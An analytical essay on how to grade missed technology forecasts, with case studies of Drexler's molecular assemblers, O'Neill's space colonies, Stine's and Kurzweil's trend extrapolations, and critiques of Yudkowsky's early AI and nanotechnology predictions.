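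Across her 423 forecasts, Mullins found that events were as likely to come before the predicted date as after it. This is evidence against the idea that forecasters always predict events too early, but she dated everything by its first occurrence, which may have contributed to the result by making some correct forecasts look years too late. Her forecasts covered population, resources and the economy as well as technology, so the overall balance may not hold for assemblers or thinking machines.

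### The Extropians' dates from 1995

The Extropians published their forecasts in issue 15 of their magazine, under the title "Future Forecasts". The contents list in Reboil's *Extropy* names the seven people who took part:

- Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer
- Stephen Bridge, who ran the cryonics organisation Alcor
- Eric Drexler
- FM-2030, a futurist who had named himself after the year he hoped to turn 100
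- Mark Miller, a computer scientist
- Max More, the magazine's co-founder
- Nick Szabo, who wrote about digital money and contracts.

Their subjects included indefinite biological lifespans and "reproducing asteroid eaters", machines that would copy themselves using asteroid material. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, introduced "Grading Extropian Predictions", a retrospective on the results.

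Drexler came last of the seven, according to a comment on *how and why to read drexler on ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter reports that Drexler expected that by 2026 there would be full molecular assemblers, the revival of people in cryonic suspension, uploaded minds, and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. None of the four has happened. The commenter may have meant outside the Earth rather than the solar system, since the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away. The commenter also credits Drexler with a good forecast in *Engines of Creation*, which predicted a global hypertext system years before the web.

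When Tabarrok graded the forecasts in 2023, 2026 was still three years away. Drexler's forecast, made in 1995 for 2026, now has a ratio of at least 31/31, or 1. We therefore know that it missed its date, but not by how much. If assemblers arrive in 2030, the ratio will be 1.1, which would count as a success under the 30% rule. If they arrive in 2100, it will be 3.4.

This makes any ranking of the seven provisional. The forecaster with the latest dates always looks best on events that have not happened, and someone who had answered "never" to everything would currently look better than all seven. Drexler ranks last because he has been the most wrong so far. We can't yet tell whether his dates for the remaining events are more wrong than the others', because those events may be decades away.

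Some forecasters stop giving dates, which leaves no new ones to grade. *The Problem with Futurism* (Hanson, 1998) quotes an email in which Max More objects to a newspaper's account of his views on longer lifespans. More says he had been unwilling to predict when a major breakthrough would come, because it depended on discoveries that nobody could time accurately. He had joined in the magazine's forecasts only three years earlier.

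### Dates that move away

When a forecaster revises a date, we can also measure how fast it recedes. I. J. Good predicted in 1962 that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, which was then 16 years away. In 1970 he expected one around 1994, which was 24 years away. In those eight years the predicted date had receded by 16 years, or two years for every year that passed.

Nobody has yet built a machine that far surpasses people at every kind of intellectual work, so both forecasts are censored. The 1962 forecast has a ratio of at least 64/16, or 4, and the 1970 forecast has a ratio of at least 56/24, or 2.3. Good's revised date was closer but still too early. The 1970 forecast allowed ten years either way, and even the end of that range, 2004, is long past.

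A receding date can be reasonable. Suppose an event has a 3.4% chance of happening in any year, whatever happened in the years before. The chance that it happens within 20 years is 1 − 0.966²⁰, or about 50%. A forecaster who knew this would correctly say every year that the event had an even chance of happening within the next 20 years, so the forecast date would move back by one year every year until the event happened.

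Good's date receded faster than that. He may still have been responding sensibly to bad news, such as learning that the problem was harder than it looked. Two dates from one person aren't enough to tell whether he updated well, but a grader should record both, because the 1962 forecast had the larger error and the 1970 one shows that Good changed his mind well before the first date arrived.

### Whether AI is always 20 years away

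People often joke that AI has been 20 years away for as long as anyone has been predicting it. Critics also often accuse forecasters of expecting it just in time to benefit themselves. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that when her colleagues predicted when people would be able to upload their minds, the dates tended to fall around their own 70th birthdays.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested both ideas in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, using 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI. To test the first, they subtracted the year each forecast was made from the year it predicted. Gaps of 15 to 25 years were the most common and made up over a third of the total. So the joke has some truth in it, but most of the forecasts were outside that range, and their predicted dates differed by decades.

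They also found that forecasts whose dates had already passed looked much like the rest. Censoring weakens that comparison, because a forecast made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it predicted a wait of 22 years or less. The failed forecasts were therefore bound to have fairly short waits.

Forecasts unrelated to thinking machines also often put events about 20 years away. In the RAND survey, the space and automation panels put the typical event about 20 years away, the science panel about 25, and the weapons panel 10. The questionnaires asked about roughly the next 50 years, which partly explains these figures. Forecasters may also favor 20 years because it is close enough to interest people but too far away for anyone to have a schedule.

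To test Maes's observation that people predict AI will arrive just within their own lifetimes, Armstrong and Sotala compared each predicted date with the year in which the forecaster could expect to die. They found no cluster of dates shortly before those years.

The looser charge, that most forecasters expect AI within their lifetimes, is hard to use as evidence of wishful thinking. A 35-year-old who expects to live to 80 has 45 years left, so a forecast of 20 years falls well within that span whatever the motive. FM-2030 chose a name that expressed his hopes, but he was unusual even among the Extropians.

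Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' dates were no different from other people's, came from a spreadsheet mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, noticed that the published data did not divide the forecasters into experts and non-experts. The column they had used seems to have recorded how each person arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one option. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. The error doesn't affect their tests of the 20-year wait and Maes's observation, which didn't use that column. But both tests depend on whose forecasts were in the collection, and Muehlhauser found that most of the forecasts in a later version came from three small clusters.

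## Finding out why a date was missed

A failed assumption explains a missed forecast only if the event would have happened on time had that assumption held. For example, a builder who finishes a kitchen six weeks late might blame the tiles, which arrived a month late. But if the electrician was also busy for those six weeks, the kitchen would have been late even if the tiles had arrived on time.

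An analyst can find out why a date was missed by listing everything that had to go right by then and checking each item against what happened. Forecasters rarely publish such a list, so the analyst usually has to reconstruct it from their calculations and budgets. It also helps to compare several explanations by what else each one predicts, because almost any explanation fits the single fact that the date was missed.

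### How an assembler would work

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients in a liquid or gas and letting them collide at random. Drexler's molecular assembler would instead hold a reactive molecule on the end of a tiny arm and press it against a chosen spot, a method called mechanosynthesis. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains that the arm's push could supply the energy for reactions that would not otherwise happen. Drexler did not think an assembler could build everything that could exist.

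He did think it could build another assembler. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints, he estimated that an assembler and its computer would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, and rounded this up to a billion to be safe. Placing a million atoms a second, the assembler would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If every copy did the same, the number of assemblers would double 36 times in ten hours, from one to about 69 billion. The calculation assumes that the copies never run out of ingredients and almost never make mistakes.

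Drexler later described something more like an ordinary factory, with no swarms of roaming robots. He set out the design in an exchange of letters that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Computers would control conveyors and arms of various sizes. The smallest arms would join molecules, and larger ones would fit the resulting parts together. He expected very high output, because a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often.

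### Why sound physics gives no date

Drexler's main argument was that well-established physics permits such a machine. Even if he is right, we can't use an argument about the finished machine to predict when it will be built. The date also depends on how many steps separate it from today's tools, how long each step takes, and whether anyone does the work.

In his letters, Drexler compared his studies with those of spaceflight before Sputnik and of chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903, 54 years before Sputnik. Physicists worked out in 1939 that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, and Fermi's team had a reactor running in 1942. The physics was sound in both cases, but the wait for Sputnik was 18 times as long as the wait for the reactor.

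Drexler sketched a route in 2003. Chemists would first build molecular machines that worked in liquid, then use them to gain some control over where reactions happened, then use that control to build better machines. He didn't say how long any of these stages would take. He also wrote that uncoordinated science projects could not achieve the goal, which would need a large engineering programme. In 1986 he reportedly expected assemblers in about 30 years. If he was assuming such a programme then, his forecast depended on a condition that nobody met.

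### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought assemblers were impossible. In 2001 he argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction happens, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

Drexler replied that an assembler would have no such fingers. Like an enzyme, it would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours as they react. Smalley objected that enzymes need water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. He asked what would replace water in guiding the molecules into place if the machine worked without it.

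Drexler answered that holding two molecules in position, correctly aligned and in a vacuum, would keep them away from anything else they might react with. If the wrong product came out, the designer could change the angle, the ingredients or the atoms nearby, or build something different. Smalley agreed that pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

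The dispute was therefore about how long that list was. Drexler expected it to be long, with millions of reactions a second and errors as rare as in a computer's switches. He had calculations to support this but no experiments, and Smalley had no experiments showing that the list was short.

Neither Drexler nor Smalley gave a date in their exchange. The closest they came was a saying of Smalley's, which Drexler quoted back to him, that scientists who say something is possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, and those who say it's impossible are probably wrong. Both parts of the saying seem right so far.

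### Where the American money went

President Clinton quoted the physicist Richard Feynman on arranging atoms one by one when he announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. The New Atlantis argued that when politicians voted to fund nanotechnology, they had Drexler's molecular manufacturing in mind.

The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) reports that 11 federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on nanotechnology in the 2005 financial year. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's achievements included shared laboratories on 13 campuses, five new Department of Energy research centres, and studies of whether nanomaterials are toxic. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* puts federal spending from 2001 to 2015 at about $20.9 billion. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* gives a little over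 $45 billion as the highest estimate of the total so far. Its examples of success are quantum dots (tiny crystals that improve the colours on television screens), the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells, and computer chips. All of these came from chemistry and materials science and did not need a machine that places atoms.

The government did not even fund a proper study of whether Drexler was right. Two days after the date on the published letters, the president signed a law ordering a feasibility study of "molecular self-assembly", according to the text reproduced by the National Academies. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, as soap molecules do in a bubble, which is almost the opposite of placing them by machine. Nanotechnology Now's *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2004) complained that the law left out molecular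 manufacturing. A commentary in the Foresight Institute's *Deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce* says its writers at first assumed that politicians had confused self-assembly with molecular manufacturing.

The National Research Council's committee looked at molecular manufacturing anyway. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such a system could perform, how fast it would run or how often it would make mistakes. The committee knew of no experimental results that would settle these questions, and believed experiments were the right way to answer them.

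### Placing carbon atoms

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 essay by a computational physicist, describes the Nanofactory Collaboration, a small group that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. The group planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, then build complex structures, then run many tools at once. They expected to finish those three stages by 2023 and have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

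Their first task was to put a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool can carry the pair only by bonding to it, so to leave the carbon behind, that bond has to break before the new bond to the surface does. In an early simulation, a germanium-tipped tool failed four times out of five, and a silicon-tipped one failed every time. In a later simulation, the germanium tool worked every time, which the essay's author found hard to believe.

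Only one experimental team joined, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, who had started out as a critic. He had a five-year British grant of £1.53 million, but his team abandoned diamond after ten months. The diamond surface was so hard to image clearly that apparently only one group had ever done it, and without an image nobody could tell whether the carbon had landed. The simulations of the tool had not addressed that problem. The team moved to silicon and made a tiny switch that it could flip by pushing.

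The essay called this line of research "fairly dead", although one commenter knew of two or three private companies working on it. Three years later, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they could place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon. They work for CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, and Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors.

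Their method turns a scanning tunnelling microscope upside down. Normally, a sharp needle scans a flat sample. Here, tall molecules stand on one silicon surface and a flat silicon chip hangs above them, so that each molecule can serve as both needle and tool. A molecule carries two carbon atoms under a protective cap of iodine. At 4 degrees above absolute zero, the researchers:

1. remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a reactive site
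2. knock the iodine off the molecule
3. bring the chip and the molecule together, going deeper by 50 trillionths of a metre on each attempt, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair
4. take an image after each attempt, until a change in the image shows that the carbon has moved to the chip.

This worked in 184 of 197 cases, or 93%. The team could also add a second pair beside the first, and stack one pair on another to make a chain of four carbon atoms. Its largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 atoms.

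Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating or the prepared sites. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 cases, or 54%, and in many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The team then made a tool to remove silicon by replacing the germanium atom with carbon, which holds on more tightly. This tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. Blue and colleagues credit the change of a single atom, but the new tool also had shorter legs, which may have helped.

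These results support both sides of the old dispute. Simply pushing molecules together often causes the wrong reaction, as Smalley argued, but Drexler was right that changing the tool or the nearby atoms can fix this, and the experiments used neither water nor enzymes. Very few reactions work so far, though, and most of them add carbon pairs or remove hydrogen or silicon.

An assembler is also still a very long way off. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, the chance of getting nine in a row right is 52%, and the chance for 100 is less than 0.1%. Drexler's self-copying machine would have up to a billion atoms, so building it would require far fewer errors or a reliable way to correct them. Blue and colleagues have only begun to correct errors, by removing stray silicon atoms. Each carbon pair also uses up a tool molecule, so the team has to line the chip up with a new one every time.

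### Testing the explanations

People who think assemblers should have arrived by now usually blame unsolved scientific problems, a lack of products to sell along the way, or a lack of political will.

The Nottingham project is the best evidence that unsolved science can cause a missed date. The team had money and stopped because it could not see what it was doing. Also, only experiments could settle some questions, because the calculated values were too close. According to Cowie and colleagues, the bond that has to break when the tool releases its carbon and the bond that has to hold differ in calculated strength by only about 1%.

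If a lack of products caused the delay, we should expect money to have gone to the kinds of nanotechnology that people could sell early, and it did. Makers of quantum dots and chips could sell imperfect versions and use the income to improve them. Nobody will buy an X made of 18 carbon atoms that has to stay at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Even the first working assemblers might not have made their inventors much money, because people would have used them to build better ones. The Ottawa team depends for money on the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company rather than on customers.

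American politics can't fully explain why nobody built an assembler. Some people argue that the United States could run huge projects from the 1940s to the Moon landings and then lost the ability. Others blame Smalley and his allies for turning the government against Drexler, and very little of the $20.9 billion did go towards assemblers. But the National Research Council found that Japan and the European Union were each spending about as much on nanotechnology as the United States, and they didn't build an assembler either. Drexler had warned that failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament, which gave rival governments a strong reason to try if they believed him.

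A broader version, in which no government believed in assemblers enough to fund them, is harder to rule out. It's also hard to separate from the scientific explanation, because governments had no experiments to convince them, and few experiments were done since hardly anyone was paying for the work.

A lack of money alone probably doesn't explain why assemblers hadn't arrived by 2016. Generous funding from 1986 might have brought the carbon results forward by ten or twenty years, but those results complete only something like the first stage of the Nanofactory plan, and on an easier material. The lack of products seems the best explanation for why so few people tried, and unsolved science the best explanation for why those who did try achieved so little. If a small company now completes the next two stages within a decade, that would suggest the science had been manageable all along, and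 this judgement would need revising.

### O'Neill's settlements and the Space Shuttle

Gerard O'Neill's plan depended on a price someone else had promised. His timetable had a first space colony of 10,000 people in 1988 at the earliest, followed by colonies of 100,000 to 200,000 people by 1996 and up to two million by 2002. To avoid lifting everything from Earth, workers would mine the Moon, use an electric launcher to throw the material into space, and build with it there. The first colony would have a mass of about 500,000 tonnes, of which 98% would come from the Moon. The other 10,000 tonnes or so, consisting of machinery, liquid hydrogen, food and people, would come from Earth. O'Neill soon proposed paying for the plan by having the settlers build solar power stations in orbit and beam the energy down.

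He and his followers counted on the Space Shuttle and freight rockets derived from it to make the trip from Earth. In the early 1970s NASA expected the Shuttle to fly about 50 times a year, carrying up to 29.5 tonnes to low orbit for about $10.5 million a flight, or roughly $360 a kilogram in the money of the time. At that rate, launching 10,000 tonnes would take about 340 flights over seven years and cost $3.6 billion, plus the cost of moving the cargo from low orbit to the colony.

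The Shuttle first flew in 1981 and made 135 flights in 30 years, with never more than nine in one year. At its average rate, 340 flights would have taken 75 years. The programme cost roughly $200 billion in 2010 dollars, or about $1.5 billion a flight, which is some 27 times what NASA promised, after inflation. This comparison is a little unfair, because the $1.5 billion includes development costs and the promised $10.5 million did not. NASA's later figure of about $450 million a flight is still eight times the promise.

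Part of the trouble was circular. NASA needed thousands of staff however often the Shuttle flew, so each flight would be cheap only if there were many flights. That required enough customers with things to launch, which in turn depended on flights being cheap.

With Shuttle flights this rare and expensive, O'Neill's timetable had no chance. But would cheap flights have saved it? We can partly test this, because cheap flights have since arrived. In 2026 a SpaceX Falcon 9 has a list price of a little over $70 million and carries about 17.5 tonnes to low orbit when SpaceX recovers the booster. That is roughly $4,000 a kilogram. NASA's $360 would be nearly $3,000 in today's money, so the price is now within about 40% of the promise. SpaceX's Falcon rockets flew about 165 times in 2025, more than three times the rate planned for the Shuttle. At that pace, they could lift O'Neill's 10,000 tonnes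 to low orbit in three and a half years. (SpaceX is developing a much larger rocket, Starship, to bring the price down further, but a target price for a rocket is what misled O'Neill.)

So the world now has roughly the launch service O'Neill was counting on, but nobody is building a colony. Other assumptions must have failed too. Nobody has opened a mine on the Moon, or even set foot there since 1972. Nobody has built the orbiting power stations either, and solar panels on the ground have become very cheap. Most Falcon flights carry SpaceX's own internet satellites, so launches became frequent because of a business unrelated to settlement.

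There were early signs that launch prices were not the only problem. O'Neill thought his first colony would cost about as much as the Apollo programme. In 1975, six years before the Shuttle flew, a NASA summer study designed a different colony for the same number of people and estimated its cost at about $190 billion, several times as much. Luu, who looked at O'Neill's forecasts more generally, thinks he deliberately favoured technologies that other futurists had neglected and then interpreted the evidence for them too generously.

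### Curves that run to infinity

In May 1961 the rocket engineer and science fiction writer G. Harry Stine published an article called "Science Fiction is Too Conservative". He plotted several trends, extended the curves and read off the dates. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, recommended the article to the Extropians' email list as an early source of ideas about the singularity, and as a warning. Among Stine's results were:

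- vehicles with people aboard would reach almost infinite speed by 1982
- one person would control as much energy as the entire Sun produces by 1981
- anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents
- the Earth would run out of room for people early in the 21st century
- a computer might have as many circuits as the human brain by 1970.

If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, extending the curve will give a date for infinity, whatever the curve measures. Suppose top speed doubles in ten years, doubles again in five, and again in two and a half. If the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or 20 years. An ordinary exponential curve gives no such date, because its doublings all take the same amount of time and its value is always finite.

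Stine's speed curve was of this kind. It combined different types of vehicle, and each new type needed its own invention and its own reason for someone to fund it. Astronauts returning from the Moon in 1969 reached about 40,000 kilometres an hour, and by 1982 nobody had gone faster. His energy curve was even further off. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun produces roughly 20 trillion times as much.

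He also used his curves to support one another. He considered whether starvation, birth control or war might slow population growth, and dismissed the idea partly because his other curves pointed the other way. This reasoning depended on the other curves being reliable, but their agreement was very little evidence because he had drawn them all by the same method.

The circuit curve was by far the best of the five, though its forecast was too early. Stine assumed the brain had four billion circuits, a figure Sullivan called pure guesswork. By 1985 the Cray-2 supercomputer had about 17 billion memory cells. If we generously count each cell as a circuit, computers had passed Stine's number, but the Cray-2 still couldn't think. The number of circuits kept growing because smaller components made chips cheaper and better, people bought more of them, and the income paid for the next generation.

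Sullivan judged Stine kindly and thought he might turn out to be "more right than wrong" overall. He also noted that the world chess champion was still human in 1996. Five months later, a computer beat the champion in a match.

### Kurzweil's extra years of life

In 2001, forty years after Stine, Kurzweil made a similar forecast about lifespans. He wrote that people had gained a few days of life expectancy a year in the 18th century and a couple of weeks a year in the 19th, and that "now we're adding almost a half a year every year". He expected the gain to exceed a year every year within ten years. He meant remaining life expectancy, so a person's expected date of death would move back by more than a year for each year they lived.

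Luu checked the starting figure. Life expectancy in the United States was rising by about 0.2 years per year, and by only 0.1 in the groups that already lived longest. The worldwide figure was 0.3, but poorer countries were catching up by preventing early deaths.

Gains like that can't continue for long. Suppose one baby in ten dies at birth and everyone else lives to 75, so that life expectancy is 67.5 years. Saving all the babies adds 7.5 years, but a country can do that only once. The next 7.5 years have to come from old people living longer, which is a different medical problem.

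The wrong starting figure accounts for 13 to 23 years of error in Kurzweil's forecast. He needed the yearly gain in life expectancy to double from 0.5 to 1 year in ten years. If the gain had started at 0.2 and doubled every ten years, it would have reached 1 after about 23 years, in 2024; if it had started at 0.1, in about 2034. But correcting the starting figure would not have made the forecast right, because the gain never doubled. American life expectancy was about 77 in 2001 and 79 in 2024, an average gain of less than 0.1 years per year.

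By 2016, according to Luu, Kurzweil had moved his date to 2029, 18 years later than the date he had given 15 years before. Luu also points out that even in 2001, a simple graph of life expectancy since 1950 would have shown roughly steady or slowing growth. Kurzweil normally likes such graphs, but here he compared a few rough figures from different centuries.

Kurzweil made a related mistake with computer chips, although he had good data on them. Luu thinks that Kurzweil's curve bent upwards largely because it included one old point from before the silicon era, when progress had followed a different path. Chip engineers expected a slowdown. For decades, smaller transistors had also used less power, so chips could run faster without overheating, but engineers knew that this was about to end. Luu recalls that it came up in undergraduate classes. Chip speeds levelled off a few years later. Forecasters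 could easily have found this information, but only by asking what was causing the trend.

Kurzweil responds to this kind of criticism by accepting that any single technology eventually levels off, but he expects a new one to take over each time. This has happened repeatedly in computing, where transistors replaced vacuum tubes and chips replaced separate transistors, so the idea has some basis. For lifespans he suggested several successors, including genomics and cloned organs, but we can't tell from a list of candidates how many years of life each will add, or when.

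Forecasters can still extend trends, which was the most successful method in Mullins's study. But Stine and Kurzweil also assumed that the trends would accelerate. That assumption needs a stronger argument, because a small change in the assumed acceleration can move the date by decades.

### A checklist

The same questions are useful before a date has passed. Forecasters can answer them for each stage of the forecast and estimate the probability that each answer will hold by the time the plan needs it. If a forecast depends on four independent assumptions, each with an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The forecast may be more likely than that to come true, because success with one assumption often helps with another, or because a second route may lead to the same goal.

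1. **What must somebody invent?** List the steps in order, and mark which ones people have carried out in experiments and which exist only in calculations. Ask an experimenter what is missing from the list.
2. **Who pays at each stage?** Name a customer or a funder for every step, including the dull ones in the middle, and say what they would get if the later steps failed. (AI companies already have products to sell, which assembler builders never did.)
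3. **Which outside price does the plan assume?** Write down the price, who promised it, and whether it depends on customers who don't exist yet. Then work out the date again with a price ten times as high.
4. **What drives the trend?** Name the cause and ask people who work on it how much longer they expect it to last. Take the current rate from published figures, preferably for whoever is furthest ahead, since others may only be catching up. If nobody can name a cause, don't assume any acceleration, and give a wider range of dates.

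## Checking individuals and close circles for overconfidence

Some forecasters miss one date after another, and each time a different assumption seems to be at fault. They may be overconfident. A long track record would help show whether they are, but few people have one, so a reader deciding whom to trust usually has to look for rougher signs.

A narrow range of dates is one sign of overconfidence. Someone who expects a technology in 20 years, give or take two, is claiming to be within 10% of the actual wait. In Mullins's study, only about 36% of forecasts came within 30%.

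Great certainty is also suspect when it rests on a single chain of reasoning. To be 99% sure of a conclusion that depends on six independent steps, a forecaster has to be about 99.8% sure of each one, and few claims about future technology warrant that much confidence.

It is also a bad sign if forecasters mention their successes but never their misses. Agreement from other people helps only if they worked the question out separately, because ten people who learned the subject from the same book may be repeating one opinion.

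### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known commentators on AI risk, was posting forecasts with dates online as a teenager. In October 1998, he told the Extropians' email list in *Re: QUICKIE PREDICTION NEEDED* (Yudkowsky, 1998) that by 2050 "at the absolute latest" nothing recognisably mortal would remain in the Solar System, unless a war destroyed civilisation first. He listed technologies such as brain implants, quantum computing and the manipulation of single atoms, and said their trends met around 2025. If only one breakthrough was needed, he thought it could come by 2005.

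He soon moved his dates much earlier. In an essay he last revised in 1999, he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought that people were virtually certain to misuse it. He remembered a graph that pointed to about 2035, but set it aside because it predated the microscopes that could move single atoms. Those microscopes were real progress, but 27 years later the Ottawa team's largest carbon pattern contained 18 atoms.

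In 2001 his small institute expected its own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute said this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. It never built such an AI, so even the latest date in that fairly wide range was too early.

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". In his scenario, a small team would add some deep insights of its own to published research and write an AI that could improve its own code. The AI would need little computing power, and its abilities would leap ahead once it passed a critical point. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", meaning roughly the knowledge and data a system has to work with.

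Yudkowsky argued that a person's genes hold less than a gigabyte of information, so the design of a brain can't be very long. He also argued that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain architecture as people but do no science, so a small change in design can make an enormous difference. Neither argument is strong evidence about computing power. A short program can take a huge amount of computing to run, and training today's language models takes whole data centres.

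### Garfinkel's argument

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay known as "Death with Dignity", which treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that this estimate deserved no more weight than one from any other smart person who had studied the subject for a long time.

Garfinkel accepted that people had reasons to defer to Yudkowsky, who had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and had developed many of the original arguments. But he thought Yudkowsky had repeatedly held dramatic, confident beliefs about technology that proved wrong or went well beyond the evidence. The nanotechnology forecast was especially relevant because Yudkowsky predicted, as he later did with AI, that a new technology was likely to kill everyone soon.

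Garfinkel gave six examples but thought only the forecasts from 1999 and 2001 were fairly clear misses. He called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a complete survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists, formed a bad impression, and used the examples that came to mind first. He had meant to present them as the main beliefs behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but realised he couldn't defend that claim.

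He also conceded that he had done little to show how to weigh the misses against Yudkowsky's expertise. Before publishing, he had estimated about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something.

### The replies

Several people thought it was unfair to use forecasts that Yudkowsky made when he was about 20. One critic compared them to a silly high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that few students devote years to an essay's conclusion or help found an organisation because of it. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky deserved credit for acting on his beliefs, since most people with alarming beliefs do nothing about them. Youth is a weaker excuse for the 2001 forecast and no excuse for the 2008 debate, when he was in his late twenties.

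Yudkowsky has also disavowed his early work. He tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. This covers the forecasts from 1999 and 2001 but not the debate. Those forecasts remain part of his track record, but the disavowal is some evidence that he wouldn't reason the same way again.

Garfinkel couldn't find anywhere that Yudkowsky had taken these particular misses into account. But a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 does mention a "teenaged futurist" who in 1999 expected a nanotechnology war before 2015 and self-improving AI around 2020. The dialogue excuses him partly because almost nobody put probability distributions on forecasts in 1999. That is a weak excuse, because RAND's experts had done so in 1964. Yudkowsky has since become reluctant to name years, and calls doing so "a cognitively harmful sort of activity".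 His reluctance avoids false precision but gives graders less to check.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected most strongly to Garfinkel leaving out that Yudkowsky had recognised the importance of AI risk long before most people, and that many researchers had since moved towards his views. Ngo called a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, whereas cautious people have no embarrassing misses because they never make bold claims.

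Garfinkel answered that having an important idea first doesn't make someone the best judge of how likely it is to be true. For example, the first person to take seriously the idea that covid escaped from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best person to ask whether it did.

Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident but thought it mattered little for most decisions. Even if his probabilities were twice as high as they should be, he could still be right about which problems to work on. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed. Consider a project to prevent a pandemic from wiping out humanity. It can save humanity only if AI doesn't destroy it anyway. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 50%, the project loses half its value. At 95% it keeps a twentieth, and at 99.99% only one ten-thousandth. (Shah had heard the last figure second-hand, and Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's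 real estimate was around 95%.)

Yudkowsky has done better on some AI milestones. In 2021 he gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected smoother progress, gave it no more than 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is modest evidence, and both had thought it unlikely.

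### What the examples can show

The 2008 debate is the most useful of the three examples, because Yudkowsky was an adult, had thought about the subject for years and didn't later disown his position. His forecasts of a small team and modest computing power look badly wrong, since the leading AI systems come from large companies with enormous data centres, but the sudden leap he forecast could still happen.

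Hanson was more accurate than Yudkowsky about computing power and data, but he also praised Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Yudkowsky thinks his own views were more accurate overall. He cites AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go without studying human games, as a result that Hanson's view didn't lead people to expect.

The examples show that Yudkowsky has been far too confident about technology more than once, including about a supposedly imminent catastrophe. That is a good reason not to adopt his stated probabilities without checking his arguments. Because the examples were hand-picked, they can't show how often he is wrong. Garfinkel's list doesn't include the 1998 forecast, which had a central date of 2025 and looks much less foolish than those from the next three years.

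The examples also can't show that he is a worse forecaster than his critics. Someone could test that by collecting every dated forecast that he, Hanson and Nick Bostrom posted to the Extropians' list over the same few years and grading them by the same rules.

Past errors also don't show how likely an AI catastrophe is. If someone with a history of overconfidence says 99%, the right answer may be 5% or 80%, and only evidence about AI can narrow that down.

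### Groups that select believers

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 engineers think a new technology will probably arrive within 20 years, and those 50 start a society. A survey of the society will show complete agreement on a forecast that 95% of the engineers doubt. The members may be right, and may even know the subject best, but their agreement isn't extra evidence, because they joined the society on the basis of already holding that view.

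The same thing can happen with sceptics. People who expect AI to take a century may not bother to study its consequences, or may gather in a department where everyone thinks talk of advanced AI is hype.

Commenters on Garfinkel's essay disagreed about how much weight to give Nate Soares's agreement with Yudkowsky. One argued that Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deserved more attention because he was a capable researcher who had entered the field much later than Yudkowsky and reached similar conclusions. Another replied that someone who disagreed with Yudkowsky would have been unlikely to become the institute's director. Christiano argued with Yudkowsky at length and still rejected many of his views. Selection is a less convincing explanation for the points on which they do agree, so their agreement is stronger evidence than Soares's.

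Deference reduces the number of separate opinions further. A standard formula gives the number of independent opinions that a group's average is worth:

Independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same error. Nobody has measured r for the 1990s futurists in Muehlhauser's collection, but suppose, as an illustration, that it were 0.5. Their 18 forecasts would then count as about 1.9 independent opinions, and adding more people could not raise the total above 2.

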